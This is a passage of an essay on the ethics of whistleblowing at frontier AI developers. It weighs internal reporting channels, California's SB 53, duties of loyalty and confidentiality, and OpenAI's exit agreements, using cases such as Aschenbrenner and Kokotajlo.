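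A mistaken report also does much less damage if it stays inside the company. In the earlier example, a public false alarm did as much harm as two deaths, whereas a private one might waste a few hours of a biologist's time, or 0.1 on the same scale. If telling managers has a one in ten chance of stopping a release that would cause 100 expected deaths, it prevents 10 expected deaths. The engineer then needs to be only about one per cent sure that her concern is real, or 0.1 / (10 + 0.1), for an internal report to be worthwhile.

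These are strong reasons to tell someone inside the company, but weaker reasons to tell everyone there. If four managers have already considered the evidence, a fifth is less likely to know anything new but will probably take just as long to answer. De George's demand that employees exhaust every internal channel therefore needs a limit.

The employees who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter accepted a limited version of the rule. They agreed to raise concerns first through an anonymous process that reached the board, regulators and an independent organisation, but only once their companies had created one. VentureBeat reported that they also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who shared confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

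### OpenAI's channels

OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on that committee at the time. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent board committee with the power to delay a release.

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy (OpenAI, 2024). Staff could report concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or a hotline. OpenAI promised to investigate alleged violations of the law or its own rules, and to send some kinds of report to the board's Audit Committee. Objections about business decisions, including product launches, went to the teams responsible for them, so an engineer's complaint about a lawful release might have gone to the people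 who had planned it. OpenAI also asked staff not to investigate concerns themselves, which made it harder for them to gather better evidence before accusing anyone.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* explains that OpenAI's legal team had a conflict of interest because it received the reports and would also have to defend the company against them. In January 2026, OpenAI gave the central role in handling reports to its Compliance team instead (OpenAI, 2026). The company now aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assign it to investigators without a conflict of interest, and update the reporter within 30 days. For some kinds of complaint, it may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

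OpenAI handles "AI Safety Concerns" differently. The Compliance team consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends, but sets no deadline for the review.

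Hiding the weapons result would probably count as misconduct, because it breaks California law. If managers published the result honestly and released the model anyway, the engineer would have a safety concern. Compliance could then close her report by confirming that the right executives had made the decision, without telling her whether the model was safe.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, called OpenAI's expanded Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). But AIWI found that the policy had no right of appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.

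### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can report anonymously through an outside firm's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern the officer's own behaviour. Anthropic also committed to monitoring and reviewing how well it follows the policy, a commitment no other frontier developer had publicly made.

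The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive were also jointly responsible for deciding whether models had adequate safeguards, so an employee who contested a decision would have reported it to one of the people who made it. Because the policy's scope is narrow, employees also cannot use it to report training that only the abandoned pledge to pause would have stopped. Anthropic deals with other misconduct under policies it had not published when AIWI wrote its assessment.

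xAI promises in its safety framework that employees can report noncompliance anonymously without retaliation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the framework for giving few details. In January 2026, AIWI listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had yet to publish a whistleblowing policy. Their employees may have good channels, but outsiders cannot check.

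### The process that California requires

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a minimum standard for large frontier developers. They must provide a reasonable process for anonymous internal reports. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company has violated the Act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with anyone accused in it.

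The legislature did not specify who should investigate, how independent they must be or when they must finish. A report that arrives the day after a quarterly briefing may not reach the directors for three months. If the company releases a model every six weeks, it could release two in that time.

The process is also open only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. The definition leaves out contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. An employee needs only good faith to use the process, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If she is sincere but careless, and her employer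 learns who she is and fires her, she may have no claim under this part of the law even though she used the channel correctly.

SB 53 lets covered employees report inside the company or go straight to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and EU law also allows direct reports to regulators. In both places, then, the rule that employees should try the company first is moral rather than legal.

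### Whether staff know and trust the channels

In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz and AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, discussed a survey of insiders. Labenz reported that most insiders at frontier developers did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted that they could tell whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern. He did not say how many people responded, and those who answer a whistleblowing organisation's survey may not be typical, so the results show that some staff know little about their reporting channels but not how common this is across the industry. The results also came before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own.

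AIWI had also interviewed about 170 governance researchers and some insiders. One senior member of a company's safety staff said the difficulty of judging a risk's severity was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated this barrier lower, though Koch warned that the sample might be too small to mean much. Many interviewees still expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to fix glaring problems by themselves, but had more doubts about uncertain cases. Colleagues ought to be most useful in those cases, because few people outside the company could understand the evidence.

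Most people who report concerns outside their company try internal channels first. AIWI cites a figure of 75 per cent for successful whistleblower cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. AIWI also reviewed six named whistleblowers in technology and AI, and found that all six had started internally and that some change at the company followed in every case. However, cases that achieve nothing are less likely to become well known.

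### When an insider may skip a step

Legislators and writers on whistleblowing accept several reasons for reporting externally before finishing the internal process: internal reporting would be futile, the harm is imminent, someone would probably destroy the evidence, the reporter would be in danger, or the organisation's leaders are responsible. Several of these reasons appear in the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, which summarises when European law may protect someone who goes public.

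**Futility and urgency.** These two are best considered together. Suppose that the engineer is right about the weapons result, so that going outside immediately would save 20 expected lives, as before. If the disclosure itself does harm equal to five deaths, the net benefit is 15. If she tells managers first, they may stop the release, which saves all 100. If they refuse, she can still go outside, unless the delay has made it too late. Let *q* be the chance that managers act and *d* the chance that waiting for them closes the outside route. Trying the company first is then worth

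*100q + 15(1 − q)(1 − d)*

| Chance that managers act | Outside route stays open | Even chance that it closes | Outside route certain to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.7 | 9.4 | 2 |
| 10% | 23.5 | 16.8 | 10 |
| 30% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 30 |

Reporting externally at once is better only if the chance that managers will act is below 15 per cent. If waiting does no harm, even managers with a two per cent chance of acting are worth trying. If the release is tomorrow and managers have a 30 per cent chance of acting, she should still tell them first, because nobody else could stop it so quickly. In this example, neither futility nor urgency is enough by itself to justify skipping internal reporting, but the two together can be.

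When a company's leaders made the contested decision themselves, *q* depends heavily on whether the engineer can tell them anything new. The full test result might change their minds if they approved the release after reading only a summary, but sending it again is probably futile if they had read it before approving.

Some deadlines are less final than they seem, even at a company that releases models weeks apart, where every decision can look like an emergency. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add a filter after release, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. If the concern is about a habit, such as dropping safety tests before every launch, the company can still correct it after the next release.

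**Destruction of evidence.** At an AI company, the test logs and messages usually sit on systems that the company controls, so a report can show a dishonest manager what to delete. SB 53 helps only partly. It requires large developers that redact information from their published safety documents to keep the full version for five years, but this doesn't cover a result that managers never put in the document. The engineer needs a specific reason to expect deletion, for example that a manager has moved discussions of the test to disappearing messages. Without one, she can reduce the risk by sending her report to several people at once.

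**Danger to the reporter.** AIWI reports that in 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the employee had first reported internally. Combined with the 75 per cent figure for successful cases, this would make people who report internally first about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who don't, since (95/75) / (5/25) is 6.3. The true ratio is probably lower, because the 75 per cent figure excludes people who didn't need the SEC because their manager fixed the problem. Employers also can't punish people for reports they don't know about.

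Reporting internally is still risky. Koch told Labenz that an employee who raises a concern with her manager's boss may see this as normal work and still get a bad performance review for it. American law also gives some employees a reason to report outside the company early. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not cover people who report only inside the company. AIWI notes that the National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those that company lawyers run.

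That advice is sensible for protecting an employee but goes too far as a moral rule, because it leaves out what the company might know and how quickly it could act. If the engineer faces a serious risk of retaliation, she need not use a channel that exposes her, but she should usually try a safer one if she has it, such as an anonymous line or a director she trusts. Kumar and Santoro think that a whistleblower who uses a channel she knows to be ineffective takes an unreasonable risk just to bear witness.

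If the chief executive approved the release an employee objects to, only the board can overrule that decision, and the employee may have no way to reach the board except through the chief executive's subordinates. Kumar and Santoro allow disclosure when there is enough evidence that top officials are complicit. If only one executive is involved, an insider should still approach directors who took no part in the decision. But a board may have less power than it seems to. Most of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023 left the board when he returned.

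### A test of exhaustion

An employee needs to be able to tell, on a given day, whether she has tried enough. She can ask whether:

1. she put her concern in writing;
2. it reached someone with the power to change the decision;
3. a reply was due before the harm could occur; and
4. the reply answered the substance of her concern.

She has exhausted internal reporting if she has done everything she can to meet the first three conditions and the company has not met the last. Silence after the deadline counts as a failure to answer. The exceptions above can excuse her from one of the steps, for example when nobody with power over the decision is safe to approach.

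Putting a concern in writing matters because managers who heard only a vague worry in a meeting may sincerely believe that nobody warned them. A short memo with the relevant test results attached is harder to misunderstand and gives everyone a dated record. It must also reach someone who can act on it. A hotline operator can't delay a release, so an engineer who uses a hotline should ask who has read her report.

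An employee who has reported a risk internally can set a deadline for an answer by working backwards from the harm. If the release is 21 days away and an official would need at least ten days to intervene, she can wait at most 11 days. OpenAI's misconduct policy would allow an update to arrive on day 30, nine days after the release. She should tell managers the date and the reason for it. A deadline of a few hours is fair only if the harm is that close.

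A reply that "the launch review is complete" doesn't answer the engineer's concern, because it only describes a procedure. If she is told that a biologist repeated the test 50 times and found that the advice always fails at the same step, her concern has been answered, even if she remains unconvinced. She then needs to find a mistake in the biologist's work before she can claim that nobody listened. Managers may also admit the danger and say that they can't delay the launch. That reply is honest, but it leaves the concern unresolved and is strong evidence of recklessness.

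The test is less demanding than De George's, because an insider need not go to the board if someone below it could have stopped the release and failed to give her a proper answer. But when time allows, it makes sense to go one level higher, to someone who did not make the original decision.

Companies could make the test easier to apply. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for "differing professional opinions" as a model. Under that procedure, a panel considers an employee's objection, and the employee can appeal the decision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for outside evaluators who work within a developer. They would report a significant concern to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if the developer's response was inadequate, and in exceptional cases to the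 government.

### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

Labenz faced this problem in late 2022, as an outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. By his account on The Cognitive Revolution, there were perhaps two dozen testers, who could easily get around the model's safety measures. His contacts at OpenAI would not answer his questions. He asked friends in AI safety for advice, told OpenAI that he was going to the board, and spoke to a director, who did not seem to have used GPT-4. OpenAI then removed him from the programme for talking to people outside the company, which he admits doing.

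The director had the power to pursue his concern, and there was time for an answer because OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023. Removing him did not explain why the safety measures had failed. He had nearly exhausted the internal channels, but that alone would not have justified going to the press. The harm was too small to justify it, since he had concluded that GPT-4 was not powerful enough to do irreversible damage.

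### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than humans. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo the previous year warning that foreign spies could steal the company's model weights and most important technical secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After a security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to some members of the board. He said human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so.

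OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking. He said the supposed leak was a document about safety and security planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive information. He also said OpenAI told him that it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the board memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. She said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

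Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo about his concern and took it to people with the power to act. He apparently set no date for a reply, which is understandable because a theft could have happened at any time. He heard that the memo was helpful, but not whether the company would fix the weaknesses, so it was reasonable for him to go to the board. De George would have required that step before any public disclosure, and it kept the information inside the company.

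Sharing the document with outside researchers needs a separate justification. Aschenbrenner sent it to get comments, not because OpenAI had failed to answer a warning, so his earlier efforts to report the security problem do not justify sharing it. If the document contained confidential information, OpenAI had a legitimate complaint, though it might still have used it as a pretext.

### The dismissal in January 2026

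*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president in charge of its product policy team, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual conversations in ChatGPT, telling colleagues that it could harm users and that OpenAI's measures against child-exploitation content were not effective enough. OpenAI said that it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

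The feature had not been released, so the company still had time to respond to the vice-president's concern. She told colleagues about it, but that does not show that she put it in writing or that it reached someone who could stop the launch. As a vice-president, she may well have done both, but the public facts do not establish that she had exhausted internal reporting. Whether she had would matter only if she had wanted to justify a disclosure. Her employer's separate accusation against her does not make her objections less serious.

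Other employees may take either dismissal as a warning not to speak up, although the complaints may not have caused the dismissals. California's SB 53 addresses this uncertainty by dividing the burden of proof. An employee must show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Aschenbrenner lost his job before the law existed, and Beiermeister's reported concerns were not about catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

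## Loyalty, confidentiality promises and exit agreements

An employee may have reported a danger to everyone in the company who could fix it, received no proper answer, and still think it would be wrong to tell an outsider. She may feel she owes the company loyalty, and she has almost certainly signed a promise to keep its secrets. Either reason can exist without the other, since a contractor may have promised secrecy to a company he feels no loyalty to, and friends owe each other loyalty without signing anything.

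### Can anyone owe loyalty to a company?

Bok thinks whistleblowers breach a real loyalty even when they are right to speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* gives reasons why people see it that way. An outside investigation can cripple an organisation with costs and restrictions, and many of those who suffer will have done nothing wrong. Members are supposed to protect the organisation from such harm, or at least not to cause it.

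According to EBSCO, Ronald Duska argues that employers have no right to demand loyalty because they give none back and care only about profit. *Loyalty in business?* (2002) reduces his argument to two premises: loyalty is appropriate only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward, and employment demands no such sacrifice. If both are true, employees have no duty of loyalty to a company, not even one that other duties could outweigh. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his view, the only remaining conflict is between what the whistleblower owes society and what he owes himself, since his employer will probably punish him.

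Both premises are doubtful. Soldiers are paid and can still be loyal to a regiment at great cost to themselves. Staff sometimes stay with a struggling company when a competitor offers them more, and managers sometimes keep paying an employee through a long illness without being contractually required to. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines loyalty roughly as a disposition to stick with an association one values for its own sake, even at a cost. By that definition, people can be loyal to a coffee chain or a crime family. The association doesn't have to be worth valuing, so an engineer who feels loyal to her company may still owe it nothing. Duska seems wrong that a company can never be a proper object of loyalty, but right that a salary does not by itself create a duty of loyalty.

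Robert Larmer takes a third position in *Whistleblowing and employee loyalty* (1992), arguing that whistleblowing and loyalty are entirely compatible. Being loyal to someone means caring about their good, which may differ from what they want. If you take a drunk friend's car keys, you defy him for his own sake. An engineer who stops her employer from releasing a dangerous model may likewise save the company from ruin. Varelius notes in *Is Whistle-blowing Compatible with Employee Loyalty?* (2009) that several business ethicists think the conflict is only apparent once we understand employee loyalty properly.

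Larmer's argument is strongest when the danger would eventually have hurt the company too, as the Pinto's fuel tank hurt Ford. It is weaker when the danger is unlikely to occur. If releasing a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack, the company will very probably profit from the release and lose money from the disclosure. Larmer could reply that doing wrong is bad for a company whatever happens to its profits. That is plausible for a friend, who has a character to protect, but less plausible for a corporation. Some whistleblowers really are trying to rescue their employer, but those who are protecting strangers at its expense don't need to claim that they are acting for its good.

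None of these positions implies that an insider must stay silent. Even if insiders owe their company loyalty, there are two ways that speaking out can be justified. A company *forfeits* loyalty when its conduct destroys the basis for it, as when managers order staff to falsify a safety report. Other people's claims *override* loyalty when the company still deserves it but something more important is at stake. In the second case, the insider still has reason to spare the company unnecessary damage, for example by giving officials a chance to act before the press finds out.

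### The mission, colleagues and management

Frontier developers tend to ask for more than ordinary loyalty, because many of them claim to exist for the public's benefit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes its "primary fiduciary duty" as being to humanity. It also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Many people joined such companies because of commitments like these.

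Whether anyone can be loyal to a mission depends partly on how loyalty is defined. *Morality of principle versus morality of loyalty* (Uys and Senekal, 2008) holds that people can be loyal only to other people or groups, not to principles. The philosopher Josiah Royce defined loyalty as devotion to a cause, but those who disagree with him prefer the words commitment or integrity. Whichever word is right, managers who used a mission to recruit staff can't fairly accuse them of betrayal for taking it seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction in early modern Europe, where subjects of a corrupt king separated their loyalty to the institution of kingship from their loyalty to him, partly to avoid charges of treason.

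These loyalties conflicted at OpenAI in November 2023. The directors who fired Sam Altman were legally responsible for the mission rather than for profit. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They complained that the directors had told the company's leaders that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". The directors' remark was a correct reading of the charter, which does not guarantee that OpenAI will survive. But the employees had colleagues and a popular chief executive to defend, as well as shares they would soon be able to sell. Many may also have sincerely believed that the mission would fare worse without the company.

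Some former employees later defended the mission against management. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in the lawsuit where Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. According to Fortune (2025), one of the twelve, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. His job doesn't make the accusation false, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he was acting out of devotion to the mission or an interest in a rival's success.

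Appeals to the mission also tend to repeat the disagreement they are meant to settle. An employee may think that a mission to benefit humanity requires a pause, while her managers may reply that it requires a careful company to stay ahead of careless ones. Neither is obviously disloyal to the mission, because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is and what rivals would do. The employee has a stronger case if she can point to something specific, such as a charter clause that managers are ignoring.

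Loyalty to colleagues is probably the strongest of the three. It is usually reciprocal, so Duska's objection doesn't apply. The biologist who told the engineer about a worrying result trusted her, and may lose his job if she reveals it. He can reasonably ask her to leave out his name and to warn him before the story appears, but not to hide a danger to thousands of strangers so that the team can avoid an uncomfortable investigation.

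An insider who has lost faith in management can also leave, or stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options "exit" and "voice", and thought loyalty was useful because it keeps people in a declining organisation long enough to try to repair it. Jacob Coxon chose exit, while Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and voiced his worries in public. Hubinger's choice resembles what political theorists call loyal opposition, or criticism that doesn't threaten the organisation's survival. Someone who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence can't honestly offer that, though she may have been a loyal critic until she reached that conclusion.

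### When a promise of secrecy binds

Suppose I promise to lend you my car, then learn that you want it for a bank robbery. I have no obligation to lend it, and I don't owe you an apology for refusing. Now suppose I promise to meet you for lunch and miss it because I stopped to help someone who had collapsed. I did have an obligation to you, but helping them was more important, so I should at least ring to explain. An insider who has promised secrecy should therefore ask whether the promise binds her to keep quiet about this particular fact and, if it does, whether the reasons for speaking outweigh it.

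Delmas accepts that a freely made promise of secrecy normally creates a pro tanto duty. A job that requires discretion may also create one, provided that the institution itself has value. But she denies that promises bind whatever their content, and draws on the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, who rejects the assumption that keeping one's word takes priority even when the promised act is deeply objectionable. Delmas illustrates this with the television series *The Sopranos*. A gangster has no duty to keep a promise to his boss to kill some rivals, or a promise to keep quiet about a murder.

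She infers that promises do not "trump other moral obligations", meaning that other obligations can outweigh them. But her examples suggest something stronger, that the gangster was never obliged to keep his promise. He doesn't owe his boss even a small apology if he goes to the police.

A company may properly keep secret nearly everything its confidentiality agreement covers, such as code, customer lists and plans for new products. The most sensible view is that the agreement binds the employee to protect those things, but not to conceal wrongdoing that managers have used it to hide. If managers lied to the public about the weapons result, the engineer isn't morally bound to conceal the lie, though she is still bound to keep quiet about how the company trained the model.

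A weakness of this view is that an insider who is mistaken about the wrongdoing will also be mistaken about whether her promise binds. For example, a manager may have left the weapons result out of the published report because a second test showed it was wrong. If competent colleagues dispute that there was any wrongdoing, she should assume that the promise binds and ask whether her reasons for breaking it are strong enough. The same applies when she wants to reveal something lawful and honest that she thinks the public should debate, such as a plan to train a much larger model.

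Brownlee argues that the formal rules of a job never fully match the moral responsibilities that justify it, because general rules can't anticipate every situation. When the two conflict, she thinks people should normally follow the responsibilities. A safety tester's contract may require her to report only to her manager, but companies employ safety testers to keep dangerous models away from the public. If her manager suppresses a result, following the rule defeats the purpose of the job.

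Delmas outlines this argument without fully defending it. It needs some limits, because almost any employee could describe the deeper purpose of her job in a way that justifies what she already wants to do. Brownlee's argument is most convincing when the company itself would state the purpose she cites and following the rule would clearly frustrate it.

### When other reasons outweigh the promise

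Some defenders of secrecy think people should keep a promise without weighing it against other considerations. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described certain duties as "exclusionary", meaning they give a person a reason to act and also a reason to disregard some of the considerations against it. If you promise to feed a neighbour's cat, you shouldn't decide each evening whether you feel like it, because the promise has settled the question. Similarly, an employee who promises confidentiality has apparently agreed not to ask about each secret whether the world would be better off knowing it.

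A confidentiality promise would give a company very little if employees kept it only when they judged that best overall. But a promise rules out only some reasons for breaking it. If you promise to look after someone's cat, tiredness is no excuse for failing to do so, but a fire in your own kitchen is. Likewise, a confidentiality promise should rule out disclosing secrets because of ordinary disagreement with the company's strategy, or a belief that the press would find them interesting, but nobody could sensibly have meant it to rule out a disclosure that would prevent a large number of deaths.

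Once the stakes are high enough for weighing to make sense, the promise can enter the earlier calculation as an extra cost. Let *K* be the moral cost of breaking it, which the insider incurs whether or not her concern is real. The concern is then worth disclosing if its probability is above

*(C + K) / (B + C)*

where *B* is the benefit of disclosing a real concern and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that breaking the promise is as bad as 0.1 deaths on the same crude scale as before. For the hidden weapons result, with *B* at 20 and *C* at 2, the threshold rises only from 9.1 to 9.5 per cent. For the safety report that came out two weeks late, with *B* at 0.1 and *C* at 2, it rises from 95 to 100 per cent, so even complete certainty would only just be enough. The figure for *K* is arbitrary, but a promise of secrecy generally matters a great deal when the disclosure would do little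 good and hardly at all when it could save many lives. If the promise doesn't bind in the first place, *K* is zero.

### What an insider still owes after breaking a promise

The philosopher W. D. Ross observed in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that when we rightly break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress, we feel "compunction", though not shame, and recognise a duty to make it up somehow to the person we promised. An insider who justifiably breaks a binding promise of secrecy is in the same position.

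A whistleblower who breaks a confidentiality promise should reveal no more than she needs to. If four pages of test results show the danger, the promise still covers the other 4,000 pages in the folder. She should also keep the company's other secrets, even if it has fired her and she is angry. When it is safe, she should tell the company what she has revealed so that it can limit the damage.

Whether a whistleblower owes the company compensation is harder to settle. If it paid her extra for her silence, she should probably return the money. She owes it nothing for customers who leave after learning the truth about a dangerous product, since it was never entitled to business that depended on their not knowing. If she carelessly included a training method in her disclosure and a competitor copied it, the company has a fair complaint about that loss.

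### Why companies want secrecy

Managers have good reasons to ask for confidentiality. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, and much of what a developer learns from it would fit into a short document. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring someone who knew them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research, including safety research, which is also costly and often easy to copy.

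Secrecy also protects the public. Thieves who obtained a model's weights could remove its safeguards, and disclosing details of a dangerous ability could help others reproduce it. An employee who wants her company to tighten security can hardly object to confidentiality in general.

Leaks can make a company less safe by discouraging the frank criticism that helps it find its mistakes. A tester might write to her colleagues, "I think our new filter is nearly useless," but she is less likely to do so if she expects to read it in a newspaper. She might say it in a corridor instead, or keep it to herself, which leaves less written evidence for the next insider who has a serious concern.

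These reasons justify keeping a lot secret, but they don't justify hiding a result that the company has misled the public about. The argument from candour also depends on managers listening. If the tester has written the same memo three times and nobody has replied, the company gains little from her candour.

### Joining agreements and exit agreements

Employees usually sign a non-disclosure agreement when they join a company. Some companies have also asked them to sign a non-disparagement agreement when they leave. Both are promises not to speak, but they differ in ways that affect their moral force.

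| | Non-disclosure agreement on joining | Non-disparagement agreement on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Revealing confidential facts | Criticism, even when it is based on public facts |
| Main purpose | To protect research, security and private discussion | To protect the company's reputation |
| What refusal costs | A job offer | Depends on the terms, from an extra payment to pay already earned |
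| Effect on a public warning | None, if the warning reveals no confidential fact | Forbids it |

Few people negotiate the agreements they sign when they take a job. The Institute for Law & AI notes that hardly anyone seriously considers turning down a job because of them. Still, a candidate who dislikes the terms can usually work elsewhere, and she knows roughly what kind of secrets she is agreeing to keep.

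A non-disparagement agreement can have a fair purpose too. When an employee and a company settle a bitter dispute, each may promise not to criticise the other. A company may also worry that a former employee will make unfair criticisms that it can't answer without discussing her private affairs. But defamation law already gives companies a remedy for damaging lies, so a non-disparagement agreement mainly adds a ban on honest criticism.

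A further objection, when the criticism concerns public safety, is that two parties can bargain away their own interests but not those of people who took no part in the agreement. If a former employee sells her silence about a danger to the public, she and the company both gain, and the public bears the loss. Her promise may still bind her not to complain that the chief executive was rude to her, but it has little or no force against an honest warning about a serious danger.

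### OpenAI's exit terms

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, Vox wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars. A termination letter published in a later Vox article (quoted in Hasnain) gave departing employees 60 days to sign a "release of claims" if they wanted to keep their equity.

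Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising OpenAI, although he believed this would cost him equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After Vox reported on the exit terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. According to Windows Central, he admitted that there had been a provision for taking back equity but said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's. The company soon told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

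Altman also said he had not known about the threat to employees' equity. Gizmodo reports that leaked documents cast doubt on this because he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. Whether he knew affects how much blame he deserves, but not whether the employees' promises were binding.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build human-level AI, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* He disclosed no test result or trade secret, so his remark was consistent with an ordinary promise of confidentiality, but the exit agreement he refused to sign would have forbidden it.

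By refusing, he also avoided making a promise he expected to break. Someone who signs such an agreement while intending to criticise the company deceives it, which is wrong unless she has a good excuse, such as coercion.

### Coercion or a hard bargain?

Promises made under coercion don't normally bind. If a robber makes you promise at gunpoint to bring him more money tomorrow, you can stay at home. But people often make promises under pressure that do bind, for instance when a seller who badly needs cash accepts a low price for a house. In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer offers a way to tell such cases apart. On his account, one person coerces another into agreeing to something if two conditions hold:

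1. the proposal leaves the other person with no reasonable alternative but to agree; and
2. it is wrong to make the proposal, typically because it threatens to leave the person worse off than they have a right to be.

Both the threat and the lack of a reasonable alternative matter. A surgeon who says "I have to amputate your leg or you will die" leaves the patient no reasonable alternative, but his consent is valid because she isn't threatening him. Under a similar rule in American contract law, a person can usually escape a contract if the other side obtained it by an improper threat that left no reasonable alternative.

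The second condition depends on what departing employees were entitled to. If OpenAI had offered an extra six months' salary in exchange for silence, the offer might have been very tempting, but anyone who refused would still have left with everything they were owed. Vested equity is different because the employee has already earned it. Technology workers often accept lower salaries in return for equity, which can make up most of their pay, according to Business Insider. Threatening to cancel it is therefore much like threatening to take back last year's wages. An employment lawyer told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

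OpenAI could have argued that nobody had an unconditional right to the equity, because under its documents employees kept it only if they signed a release. But a release of claims ordinarily means a promise not to sue. Someone who joined the company on those terms could expect to give up her right to sue, but not to learn when she left that she also had to stay silent about the company for life. Agreeing in advance to sign a document does not commit a person to whatever the other side later writes in it. OpenAI's threat therefore seems to have been wrongful even if its contracts allowed it.

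The condition that there be no reasonable alternative is less clearly met, because Kokotajlo refused to sign. But some people refuse to hand a robber their wallet, and this doesn't show that those who comply act freely. The test is whether the company could reasonably expect someone to give up most of her savings to avoid signing. It could not expect this of most employees, particularly those with children or a mortgage. For someone who was already rich and had little equity at stake, the pressure was closer to that of a hard bargain.

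OpenAI never carried out its threat to take away former employees' equity, but that makes little difference, since a robber with an unloaded gun still coerces a victim who thinks it is loaded. Former employees who signed to keep their equity therefore had good grounds to regard their promise not to criticise OpenAI as void, even before the company released them from it. Those grounds did not apply to the confidentiality promises they had made on joining, when they faced no such threat.

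The secrecy of the exit terms made matters worse. Job candidates couldn't learn from former employees what they would have to sign when they left, and staff who were considering resignation couldn't easily share what they knew. Outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied or because they had promised not to speak.

### What US trade-secret law already permits

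A confidentiality promise may have little moral force in a particular case and still expose an employee to a lawsuit. American law has contained an important exception since 2016. In the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions, Congress gives people immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret:

- in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney; and
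- solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law.

A person may also include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal, which the public can't read. An employee who sues over retaliation may give the secret to her attorney and use it in the case if she takes similar precautions.

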